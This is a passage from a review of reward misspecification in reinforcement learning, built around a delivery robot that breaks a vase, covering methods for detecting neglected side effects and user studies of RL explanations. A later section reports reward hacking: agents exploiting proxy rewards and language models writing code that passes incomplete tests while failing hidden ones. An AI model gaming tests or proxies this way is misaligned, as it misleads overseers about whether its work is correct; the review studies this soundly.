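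Merker and colleagues express this by giving each feature $i$ two numbers: $\theta_i$ for how much the person values it and $\beta_i$ for how much attention they paid to it. The probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Bigr)$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the feature's total over the demonstration. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the outcome. If $\beta_i$ is zero, every value of $\theta_i$ fits the demonstrations equally well, and no amount of analysis will recover it.

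Their method, ambiguity-sensitive querying, uses variance to look for neglected features. People who pay attention to a feature tend to keep it steady. If three demonstration trips in the office pass the vase at 10, 50 and 90 cm, the variance is (40² + 0² + 40²)/2 = 1,600. If the parcel tilts by 2, 3 and 4 degrees on the same trips, the variance is 1. An engineer can't compare the two variances directly, because the units differ and some features vary more than others regardless of attention. The method therefore simulates teachers who attend to different combinations of features and records how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they don't.

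It then compares every possible set of neglected features. Say that a variance of 1,600 is eight times as likely if the teacher ignored the vase as if they attended to it, and that the parcel's variance is a tenth as likely if they ignored the tilt. With no prior reason to favour any set, the results are:

| Neglected features | Relative likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
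| Distance to the vase | 8 | 81% |
| Tilt of the parcel | 0.1 | 1% |
| Both | 0.8 | 8% |

The robot tells its teacher that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the vase, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on that distance. It then learns about the vase mainly from the new demonstrations, and about everything else mainly from the old ones.

In a simulator, the method usually needed fewer extra demonstrations to recover the teacher's preferences than asking about features at random did. The simulated teachers gave ten demonstrations at first and up to five more on request.

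The variance test can miss a side effect when the surroundings limit how much the behaviour can vary. In a narrow corridor, every trip might pass the vase at 20 cm, whether or not the teacher had considered it. The variance would be close to zero, so the robot would have no reason to ask.

The list of features also has to stay short, because each new feature doubles the number of sets to compare. Merker and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.2, shorten it by judging whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. They told the model to leave a feature out if its effect was unclear. This saves the teacher from pointless questions about forks and apples, but leaving out unclear features is a poor default for finding side effects. A model that has not been told about the receptionist's gift could easily remove the vase from the list before the robot checks any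 variances.

### A study with a real robot arm

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm, a Franka FR3, to carry a mug. Each person taught it under three conditions. In one, the arm only asked for demonstrations. In another, it carried out the movement it had learned so far before asking. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, and an experimenter read the request aloud. Everyone gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, the distance to a person and the distance to a laptop.

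The researchers added these demonstrations to a fixed initial set, learned a reward function from the combined set, and measured how much the behaviour it favoured had improved. A change of 1 would mean going from the worst available behaviour to the best.

| Request for demonstrations | Extra weight on the neglected feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation naming the feature | Yes | +0.021 |
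| Explanation naming the feature | No | −0.017 |
| No guidance | No | −0.018 |
| After watching the robot | No | −0.016 |

Only the full method improved the reward function, by about 2 per cent of the scale. Demonstrations that followed an explanation did no better than the others unless they received extra weight. When the researchers gave the extra weight to all three conditions, the explanation condition still did best, but the differences were no longer statistically significant.

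Merker and colleagues reply that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot can't assume the teacher was thinking about the laptop. That is a reasonable defence of using the explanation and the weighting together, but the study doesn't establish that hearing an explanation leads people to give more useful demonstrations.

The explanation did direct people's attention. After hearing the feature named, they reported emphasising it in 23 of 24 tasks. After watching the robot move, they reported emphasising only other features in 9 of 24. People often couldn't tell which feature was at fault from watching a faulty movement, even though they knew the possible features.

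Two parts of the design made the task easier than finding a side effect in an office. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find it. The researchers also told participants all four objectives at the start (keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, avoid the laptop and avoid people) and repeated them before each condition, so nobody had to realise unaided that a laptop might matter. Participants didn't find the explanations noticeably less tiring than the alternatives. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance.

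### Letting the robot choose the situations

Mahmud and colleagues take their test states from the recorded trips, either at random or as the tester chooses. If the reward is a weighted sum, the choice makes little difference to a gradient explanation, because the scores are the same in every state. With a neural network, the scores can differ between states. A network might penalise breaking the vase when the robot is carrying a parcel but not when it is returning empty, and a tester who asked only about trips with a parcel would approve the reward.

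Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, have the robot choose. Their method, adaptive feedback selection, is meant for a robot that can do its task but knows nothing about side effects and begins by assuming that every action is harmless. It proceeds as follows:

1. The robot groups states with similar features, such as those with a vase on carpet, those with a vase on a hard floor and those with no vase.
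2. It picks some states from every group. Groups in which earlier answers contradicted its predictions get more questions.
3. It chooses a form of question, taking into account how informative that form has been, how much effort it costs the person and how likely they are to answer. Forms that it has seldom used get a bonus.
4. It trains a classifier on the answers, to predict whether each action causes no harm, mild harm or severe harm. These predictions become penalties of 0, 5 and 10.

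The person might approve or reject an action, say how bad it is, pick the safer of two actions, correct the robot as it moves, or demonstrate a safe action. The robot can also use the direction of the person's gaze.

Asking about every group helps reveal side effects. The delivery robot would ask about a state with a vase because such states exist, even though the reward function ignored vases and nobody suspected a problem. By contrast, several of the methods for choosing video clips rank moments by expected reward, so they would probably leave out the vase.

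Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated settings, including one with vases, and it reduced side effects about as well as the alternatives or better. But it also raised the robot's average travel cost, from 36 to 49 in a task where it had to cross a city and from 36 to 63 in the vase task. A robot that knew the true penalties from the start averaged 54 in the vase task. Anand and Saisubramanian call the effect on the task small, but people using the robot might disagree. The researchers simulated the human answers in three of the settings and used existing recordings of human players' moves and gaze for the fourth, an Atari game. They assumed that all the feedback was accurate and left a study with people for later.

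### Marking bad behaviour and giving a reason

A person can also supply the explanation. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method that pauses training at intervals and shows the user the ten runs that score best under the current reward function. The user marks any stretch of bad behaviour and gives a reason, which can be a feature, an action, or a rule such as "more than five orders in a week".

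When the receptionist marks a stretch in which the vase falls, naming the vase as the reason lets the method produce 10,000 similar examples from that one mark. It keeps the vase's part of the record and randomises everything else. A neural network learns from these examples to predict how often the receptionist has marked such behaviour. The next round of training subtracts that number, multiplied by a fixed factor $\lambda$, from the robot's reward.

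Gajcin and colleagues tried ITERS on three reward functions that left out a cost:

| Task | Missing cost | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal on a grid | Turning on the spot | 3 |
| Manage a shop's stock | Deliveries | 4.34 |
| Drive on a motorway | Changing lanes | 123.33 |

With a suitable $\lambda$, the programs behaved much like ones trained on the complete reward function. The motorway needed far more marks because a car can change lanes too often in many different ways. A simulated user supplied all the marks by a fixed rule, so the counts apply to a user who never overlooks anything.

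The size of the penalty depends on $\lambda$ and on how long the user keeps complaining. Suppose the original delivery robot has returns of 6 for the short route and 4 for the long one, and each round of marks adds 0.5 to the penalty for a broken vase. The short route's return falls to 5.5, 5, 4.5, 4 and then 3.5. After the fifth round the robot switches to the long route, the receptionist has no more breakages to mark, and the penalty stays at 2.5, which is just enough. If new furniture lengthened the long route to 8 moves again, the robot would go back to breaking the vase, and the receptionist could resume marking only after more breakages. Feedback that stops once the behaviour looks right tends to leave a penalty that works only in the present surroundings.

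### When the feature is not on the list

All of these methods need the vase to be among the robot's features. REVEALE scores the features in the robot's state, and ambiguity-sensitive querying calculates variances for a list of features that somebody has written. Adaptive feedback selection groups states by their features, so a robot whose state doesn't include the vase would treat a corridor with a vase and one without as identical. The methods can all deal with a side effect that the reward function omits, but only if the robot's features represent it.

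ITERS is a partial exception because the receptionist could mark the stretch of corridor where the vase stood. The robot would then learn to avoid that place, but not the vase itself.

Letting people add features in their own words is a more direct solution. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model to revise a robot's list of features after each complaint. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add the distance to the laptop, broaden that to all electronic devices, and remove a feature that seems irrelevant, such as the distance to a bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. In seven simulated navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59 on some of them,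 mainly because its features were too narrow or because irrelevant ones remained.

Twelve people typed corrections for a simulated arm and rated FLEX as more robust to unintended consequences than the method that only added features. But they could see the desired movement next to the robot's actual movement, so the fault was much easier to spot than it would be in an office.

A complaint can add the vase to the list only if the robot can detect it, because the language model writes code to calculate the new feature and that code needs the vase's location. The model also relies on common sense about what people value, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that this fails for personal or surprising preferences. Common sense would probably be enough to broaden "vase" to "fragile objects", but it might not be enough to handle a request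 to protect a chipped plastic vase because a friend made it.

### When the answers are wrong

A person can misjudge an explanation, and in some methods one such mistake can do lasting damage. The version of REVEALE for weighted sums gives zero probability to any reward function that conflicts with even one answer, so a single mistaken comparison can permanently rule out the true reward function. If a tester gets one comparison in a hundred wrong, the chance of completing 64 without a mistake is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53 per cent. At one in twenty, it is below 4 per cent. A mistake between two similar explanations may do little damage, because nearby candidates remain. The neural-network version treats answers as evidence rather than as strict rules, so mistakes should affect it less.

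Approving too readily is also risky. When a tester approves an explanation, REVEALE treats its scores as exactly right, and for a weighted sum those scores are the weights of the reward function. Suppose the receptionist sees this explanation:

- delivery: +10
- move: −1
- vase broken: −1

The list looks sensible because it counts deliveries as good and broken vases as bad, so the receptionist approves it. The robot now has confirmation that a vase is worth one move, so it will keep taking the short route. A zero or a wrong sign is easy to notice in such a list, but a number of the wrong size isn't. Asking the receptionist "would you break the vase to save two moves?" would be much more likely to get the right answer.

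A robot may misinterpret even a careful answer. When Merker and colleagues' arm was uncertain about the laptop, some participants demonstrated a safe working distance, moving closer to the laptop than they had in the other conditions. Others kept the mug as far away as they could. The average distance across the group hardly changed, but the spread grew. Merker and colleagues suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour along with the name of the feature.

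Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated people who are always right. Mahmud and colleagues (2024) name guarantees for less accurate testers as a goal for future work. Even accurate testers can honestly disagree. A manager who wants parcels delivered quickly might approve a score of 0 for the vase, while the receptionist would reject it, so the robot would learn a different reward function depending on which of them it asked.

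## How well explanations help people find faults

The simulated testers who corrected robots' reward functions never overlooked a wrong score, but real people do. An explanation that contains evidence of a side effect doesn't help if readers miss that evidence. Researchers have tested many explanations on people, but they measure success in different ways, and only some of their measures are closely related to finding faults.

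### Four standards of success

In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) distinguish three common ways of judging an explanation and propose a fourth, repair. The table applies all four to the explanation "6 against 4", which compares the delivery robot's Q-values for its two routes.

| Standard | What researchers measure | How "6 against 4" would do |
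|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How people rate the explanation | Badly, since most people learn little from bare Q-values |
| Faithfulness | How closely the explanation matches the program's own calculations | Perfectly |
| Prediction | Whether people can tell what the program will do, or what it is pursuing | Well, for the turn at the junction |
| Repair | How well a faulty program works after somebody has used the explanation to fix it | Badly, since it leaves out the vase |

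An explanation can be faithful and let people predict the robot's route without revealing that the robot breaks a vase. Faithfulness still matters, because an engineer who relies on a false explanation may change the wrong part of the reward function. *XRL-Bench* (2024) measures faithfulness by computer. It warns that people favour simple explanations, so relying too much on human judges may reward persuasiveness.

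Satisfaction is the weakest guide to finding faults. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that ratings record opinions, and that these may shift with the wording of a question and with who answers it. They want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation, and suggest five measures for debugging:

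- **Next action.** People predict the program's next move. This is easy to check, but one move reveals little about a task that takes hundreds.
- **Goal.** People choose the program's goal from a list. Researchers have to train a separate program for each goal.
- **Sub-goal.** People predict what the program will try to achieve next. Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal.
- **Counterfactual.** People identify a change to the situation that would make the program act differently.
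- **Time.** Researchers record how long people take to answer, which is easy to measure but very noisy.

The goal and counterfactual measures are the most relevant to side effects. If the receptionist can work out from an explanation that removing the vase would not change the robot's route, they have learned that the robot ignores the vase, which they would not need to know to predict its next turn.

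### Predicting moves and priorities

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked 124 people with no AI training to watch a program play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which object the program would attack and then saw its choice. One group saw only the game. The others also saw saliency maps, reward-decomposition bars, or both.

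At the end, everyone described how the program made decisions. People who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen only the game. Overall, people who had seen reward bars also gave significantly better descriptions than those who hadn't. The same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of statistical significance.

Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed an error in the program's Q-values. The Q-values predicted heavy penalties for damaging the program's own side, even when it was attacking an enemy and would not go on to attack an ally. The cause was a learning rule, also used by Erwig and colleagues, that counts the random moves a program makes during training. The researchers had not planted this error, so the result is rare evidence that people can find an unexpected fault by reading an explanation.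 However, most of the about 60 people who saw the bars didn't mention it.

People given more explanation did not reliably make better predictions. At three of the decision points, those who had both kinds of explanation did worst and those who saw only the game did best. One person who saw only the game correctly guessed that the program would attack the weakest enemy, while some people with both kinds of explanation tried to take all the information into account. The group with both kinds also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) likewise found that people predicted a Pac-Man program's moves no better with saliency maps than with plain screenshots.

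In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people about programs' priorities instead of their moves. They trained simulated cars and Pac-Man programs with different rewards, and people judged which of two rewards each program prioritised, or whether it gave them equal priority. The researchers analysed answers from 127 people for the cars and 159 for Pac-Man. Some people saw short videos, and others saw still images with reward bars. The researchers chose the moments to show either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir's method for finding important moments.

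Reward bars improved people's answers in both settings. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and combining it with reward bars was no better overall than using the bars with random moments. The combination did look useful when two rewards were close in size. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and the share of correct answers was

- 55 per cent with reward bars and HIGHLIGHTS
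- 44 per cent with reward bars and random moments
- 26 per cent with HIGHLIGHTS videos
- 18 per cent with random videos.

Random guessing among three answers would be right about 33 per cent of the time, and even with the best explanation here, nearly half the answers were wrong. Finding a mis-weighted effect often requires this kind of fine comparison, for instance between a vase penalty of 1 and two saved moves worth 2.

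The study is limited for anyone interested in damage, because the bars apparently had no separate entry for crashes. Every car also lost 3 points for a crash, but Septon and colleagues split the reward only into its three positive types. They also used the hybrid reward architecture, whose parts can add up to a return that no course of action can produce. People's answers improved anyway, probably because they only had to say which reward mattered more.

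### Telling which goal a program learned

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran the closest test so far of whether people can work out a reward function from an explanation of behaviour. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man programs, each with a different reward:

- 1 point for each dot it eats
- 1 point for each energy pill or ghost it eats
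- 0.5 points for each time step it survives
- −0.5 points for each time step it stays alive, so that it learns to die quickly.

One hundred people looked at positions from the game, each with an explanation of what one of the programs would do there, and chose which of the four goals that program had. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Participants also rated how well each kind had helped them understand the goal, from 1 to 5.

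| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar position during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the videos were clearly better than guessing for every goal. The reward forecasts worked mainly for the program whose goal was to die, because its rewards were the only negative ones. People identified that goal 50.5 per cent of the time, but averaged only about 30 per cent for the other three. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for a given goal, neural networks rely on different parts of the screen from those people consider important, which would consistently lead people to the same wrong answer.

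Participants judged their own understanding poorly. They rated the one-sentence descriptions almost as highly as the videos, although their answers after reading the descriptions were barely better than guesses. Those answers were right only 20.8 per cent of the time when participants felt "very confident", compared with 28.6 per cent when they felt "unconfident". Confidence was a better sign of accuracy with the videos, where the figures were 60.3 and 31.2 per cent.

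The program that learned to die is the study's closest equivalent to a badly wrong reward function. Even with videos, people identified its goal in only 45 answers, while they chose pills and ghosts in 28 and survival in 21. Many people apparently thought, wrongly, that its behaviour had a sensible purpose. An observer in the office could make the same mistake and conclude that the delivery robot is simply being efficient.

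These figures may underestimate how much the explanations can help. The programs sometimes played badly even at pursuing their own goals, some participants found the survey confusing, and it had no attention checks after the opening questions. But the right answer was always on the list, which is an advantage an auditor wouldn't have.

People could not identify some faults in a reward function from behaviour, however good the video. Suppose the furniture is in its original place and people have to tell whether the delivery robot's penalty for a broken vase is 0, 1, 3 or 300. The robot takes the short route if the penalty is 0 or 1, and the long one if it is 3 or 300. The table shows the best average score that a perfectly attentive person could get if all four penalties were equally likely.

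| Explanation | Penalties it cannot tell apart | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a trip | 0 and 1; 3 and 300 | 50% |
| Forecast of rewards on the chosen route | 3 and 300 | 75% |
| Accurate Q-values for the vase on both routes | None | 100% |

Videos did best in Towers and colleagues' study because the four goals led to visibly different play. Videos would do worst here, although the video of the short route would show the vase breaking.

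People may do better if they consciously reason about rewards. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people how simulated robots behave in two grid worlds, and found that those who worked backwards from the robot's moves to its rewards were best at predicting its behaviour. To stop participants from relying on what they already knew, the grids showed mud as yellow squares and recharging stations as green hexagons. This is sensible in a study of learning, but a side effect that the reward function omits is obvious only to someone who knows what the objects are, and participants had no reason to object to a robot driving over a yellow square.

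### Looking for planted faults

Researchers also test explanations by giving people a program with a deliberate fault and asking what is wrong with it. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio put such a fault in a reward function. Their programs played Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across a river on logs. Programs gained 5,000 points for a successful crossing and lost 200 for an ordinary death, but the faulty one lost 10,000 for dying in the river. Sequeira and Gervasio also gave it low initial Q-values, which made it less likely to discover the far bank by exploring. In 2,000 test games it never drowned or got across, but stayed on the near side until a car hit it or time ran out.

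The 77 people in the analysis watched clips of this program and two others, and marked where each "player" needed more practice. The researchers tried 11 ways of choosing clips, such as common moments, rare moments and moments of uncertainty. None of them led viewers to this program's real problem, which was jumping onto the logs. Viewers thought it needed practice everywhere.

The scoring was also unfair, because it compared viewers' answers with the places where each program died. The faulty program never died in the river, so a viewer who correctly chose the river would have lost marks. Viewers also believed the players were human, so they had no reason to suspect a reward function. The result still illustrates a limit of video, since it is hard to see from clips that a program is avoiding something it should do.

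*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) reports a more successful test. The researchers trained two programs to play the arcade game Space Invaders and hid one program's own ship from it. The two programs had nearly the same average score, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching. The test is a good parallel to side effects because a robot can break a vase and still do its job perfectly well.

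Each explanation showed how the game screen would have to change for the program to choose a different action. One group of 30 people saw altered pictures generated by a neural network. A second group of 30 saw the closest real image, from a store of 25 million, in which the program had acted differently. Everyone first watched both programs play, said which one they thought was faulty, and answered again after seeing 20 explanations.

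| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after | "Can't tell" before | "Can't tell" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 57% | 90% | 10% | 3% |
| Closest real image | 63% | 47% | 7% | 23% |

After seeing the generated pictures, 60 per cent of the first group could also name the hidden object, which none of them could do before. The clue was that the ship never moved in the faulty program's pictures, because its position had no effect on what the program did. In the closest real images, the ship often moved along with many other things, which hid the clue.

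The fault in the Space Invaders study was in what the program could detect, and its reward function was sound. But a similar method might work for a side effect that the reward function leaves out. If none of the generated pictures changed the vase, an engineer could suspect that the vase made no difference to the robot's choices. The engineer couldn't tell whether the robot failed to detect the vase or detected it and ignored it. The generator would also have to draw the vase and everything else in the office. Participants in the study knew that one program had a fault, and they chose the hidden object from a list of four.

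An auditor who already suspects a particular fault may prefer to search for it. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a tool for searching recordings of a program's behaviour. The user describes the start and end of a clip with drop-down menus, can add a condition for the time in between, and receives up to four matching clips. The tool doesn't use the reward function, so a user could search for clips that begin with an intact vase and end with a broken one, even if the robot's designers had never thought to penalise breaking it. But someone would first have to add the vase to the menus.

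The researchers tested ASQ-IT with a simulated car that drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and from then on tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had studied AI watched two examples, suggested what might trigger the change, and then checked their ideas. Eight used ASQ-IT and five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. According to Rachum and colleagues, the HIGHLIGHTS group suggested more correct triggers at first, and the ASQ-IT group did better only once people began checking. With groups this small, either difference could easily be due to chance. Still, it makes sense that a search tool is better for testing a suspicion than for forming one, and people usually don't yet suspect an omitted effect.

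### Testing explanations by repair

Finding a fault is only useful if somebody can then correct it. Rachum and colleagues' proposed benchmark, EvalXRL, tests both steps together, with a language model in place of a human engineer:

1. Researchers plant a fault in a program's training code or surroundings.
2. A coding agent receives the faulty program, its source code and one explanation method. The agent can use the method repeatedly to test different ideas.
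3. The agent changes the code, retrains the program if necessary, and submits a repair.
4. A separate computer environment, which the agent can't alter, measures how well the repaired program performs.

Several of the planned faults are in the reward function. In a small grid with large treasures worth 10 points and small ones worth 1, one fault cuts the large reward to 1.5, so the program earns more by staying near the small treasures. Another fault makes a traffic controller switch its lights back and forth, which increases the number of cars passing per second while the queues grow longer.

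The repair score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

where $P_{\text{broken}}$ is the faulty program's performance, $P_{\text{post}}$ is its performance after the repair, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ is the performance of a program that never had the fault. The benchmark limits the result to between 0 and 1.

Suppose a robot's performance in the office is 10 for a delivery, minus 1 for each move and 3 for each broken vase. A robot whose reward function omits the vase takes the short route, and its performance is 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. A robot with the right penalty takes the long route, and its performance is 4. A repair that sends the faulty robot along the long route therefore scores (4 − 3)/(4 − 3) = 1. A repair that made the robot stand still would give a performance of 0 and a score of (0 − 3)/(4 − 3) = −3. The limit raises this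 score to 0, the same as for a repair that changed nothing, so Rachum and colleagues also plan to report the score without the limit.

The score can measure a side effect only if the researchers include the damage in $P$. If they counted only completed deliveries, the faulty robot would perform as well as the clean one, so the denominator would be zero and the score undefined. A full score also applies only to the surroundings where the researchers measure it, since rearranged furniture could make the robot break the vase again.

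The main result for each explanation method is how much it raises a coding agent's score compared with the same agent working without any explanation. For comparison, another agent receives a plain description of the fault. The gap between this agent's score and a perfect one indicates how hard the repair is once the cause is known. Each combination of fault and method gets at least six runs.

Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse for at least one fault. They expect this when an explanation accurately describes a symptom but draws attention away from the cause. Reward decomposition could do this in the office. It correctly attributes the short route's whole advantage to movement, so an agent might halve the penalty for moves. The short route would then have a return of 8 and the longer route 7, so the robot would still break the vase, as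 it would with any positive penalty for moves.

The 2026 paper sets out the design and these predictions, but leaves the first trial to a later paper. The trial's results would not necessarily apply to people, because a language model reads text differently from how an engineer watches a video, and it may have learned about common programming faults in training. Rachum and colleagues suggest interviewing about 12 people with programming experience to see how far their judgements agree with the model's.

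### When explanations mislead

Several of these studies suggest that an explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation. In the Space Invaders study, accuracy fell from 63 to 47 per cent among people who saw the closest real images, though the fall was not statistically significant. Everyone in both groups said the explanations had been useful. These ratings, together with the overconfident answers in Towers and colleagues' study, are good evidence that people can't reliably tell when an explanation hasn't helped them. Rachum and colleagues also cite an experiment in which misleading explanations manipulated people's trust in programs that classify data. They cite a test of language models too, in which tools that did well on their own often failed to help an investigating agent.

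The usual reply is that such failures depend on the task and the comparison. Saliency maps did no better than screenshots for predicting moves and no better than guesses for identifying goals. But in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), 31 students watched a program that had learned to rely on hint pixels added to the screen of the game Breakout. Without saliency maps, 67.7 per cent thought the program was mainly following the ball. With them, the same percentage correctly said that it was attending to the hints. Saliency maps suit this task because they show which parts of the screen a program attends to, but they are badly suited to identifying its goals.

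Reward decomposition also did well partly because the questions suited it. Septon and colleagues asked participants which reward mattered more, and they acknowledge that the bars may have fitted this task too well. A question about something the bars didn't show would have been a much harder test. The choice of comparison also matters, and the study of the XRL-DINE dashboard had no comparison group.

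This reply explains why the results differ, but an auditor still can't choose a method to suit a fault that nobody has found yet. Instead of relying on high user ratings, a sensible precaution is to test the method first on a robot with a known side effect, and to compare how well people find it with and without the explanation.

### The missing tests on real robots

The faults and rival goals in this section's comparative studies were all in games and simulations, and none of the studies planted a side effect in a physical robot. The Franka arm study used real hardware, but its participants didn't have to find the neglected feature themselves.

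It would be fairly easy to test directly whether explanations help people find faults. Researchers could train two delivery robots that are equally quick and reliable, one of which knocks over cheap vases when nobody is in the corridor. Some participants would receive explanations of both robots, while others would receive only the robots' delivery records. The researchers would then ask whether either robot should go into service, without mentioning vases unless a participant did first.

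## What the robot cases show about specification failures in general

People who write reward functions for traffic systems, games and chatbots make the same mistakes as the delivery robot's designers. Side effects are one result of reward misspecification, a mismatch between a reward function and what people want. Other misspecified reward functions cause the agent to fail at the task itself, and some agents fail even with a correct reward function. Methods for explaining a robot's behaviour can help with several of these problems, but a method that exposes one may hide another.

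### Three faults in reward functions

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call a written reward function a proxy, because it stands in for the true reward, meaning what the designers really want. They describe three ways in which the two can differ, using the example of a city that manages its traffic:

- **Misweighting.** The proxy counts the right things at the wrong size. The city wants short journeys and low emissions, but penalises hard acceleration too lightly.
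- **Wrong concept.** The proxy measures something else in place of the goal. The city judges congestion by average speed instead of journey time. Pan and colleagues call this fault "ontological".
- **Limited scope.** The proxy measures only part of the area or period that matters. The city monitors speed on its highways and pushes the congestion into local streets.

This classification compares two reward functions. Whether an effect is mis-weighted, omitted or unrepresented also depends on what the robot's description of the world includes, so the two systems overlap only partly:

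| Fault | Example in the office | What happens to the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | A broken vase costs 1 point | Mis-weighted effect |
| Wrong concept | A microphone measures damage by noise, and the vase falls on a thick rug | Omitted effect if the robot's state records the vase, otherwise unrepresented |
| Limited scope | Breakages count only beside the front desk | Omitted effect if the robot's state records the vase, otherwise unrepresented |

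A wrong concept can make reward decomposition misleading. With the microphone, the list of parts would include a "damage" row with a value of 0 for both routes, and an engineer could easily conclude that the short route was harmless. Without that row, someone might at least ask about damage. If the robot's state recorded the vase, a comparison of expected outcomes would show it broken on the short route, contradicting the 0.

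### More capable agents

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each proxy. Larger networks earned less of the true reward with five of the nine proxies, and with four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. The five were three of the four proxies with a wrong concept, one of the four with misweighting, and the only one with limited scope. Nine proxies are too few to rank these faults.

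In one task, a neural network controlled a few of the cars joining a highway, and its proxy reward was average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer slowed down, so average speed rose, but the average journey took longer because some passengers never arrived. An accurate explanation of a small network's behaviour would not have revealed that larger networks would do this.

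Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors whose scores they report got below 60 per cent on at least one of five tests, where guessing would give 50.

Their networks were small by current standards, and later results are mixed. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models to write code that had to pass an incomplete set of tests. The share of solutions that passed these tests but failed the complete set was 8 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 per cent at 7 billion and 65 per cent at 14 billion. This looks like a threshold, although three model sizes are too few to show how sharp it is.

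*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, though never zero, and the largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The paper treats the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it may be incompetence, since a weak model can try to make two features work together and fail. The two findings therefore contradict each other less than they seem to.

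Theory supports the general worry about misspecified rewards, but not the idea that failures appear abruptly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that the true reward eventually falls when an agent optimises a proxy aggressively. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly says that a high proxy reward indicates real quality early in training but later stops doing so. Sudden changes happen, but an engineer shouldn't assume that a fault will appear suddenly or that it will give gradual warning.

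Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain why sensible designers choose such proxies. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. The designer has ordinary driving in mind, and the correlation breaks down only when a program optimises speed in ways ordinary drivers don't.

Their remedy is to penalise a program for departing from ordinary behaviour. Penalising differences in the states it visits worked better than penalising differences in its actions, and the action penalty was hard to tune in some of their tasks. The office example shows why this might be so, since a robot that switches to the short route makes one different choice at the junction but then passes through entirely different places.

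### A reward function as evidence

A reward function that designers write for certain situations is weak evidence of what they want in other situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this idea. In its example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the function literally will drive into lava.

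However, Alice tested her reward function only where there was no lava. A function with a large penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour there, so the missing penalty says nothing about her wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write functions that work well in the practice setting:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, G^*(\tilde r)\bigr)$$

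Here $\tilde r$ is the written reward function and $r^*$ is the true one. $G^*(\tilde r)$ is the true return that a robot following $\tilde r$ gets in the practice setting, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions.

Suppose the true penalty for breaking the vase is equally likely to be 0 or 3, the designer could write either number, and $\beta$ is 1. The designer writes 0.

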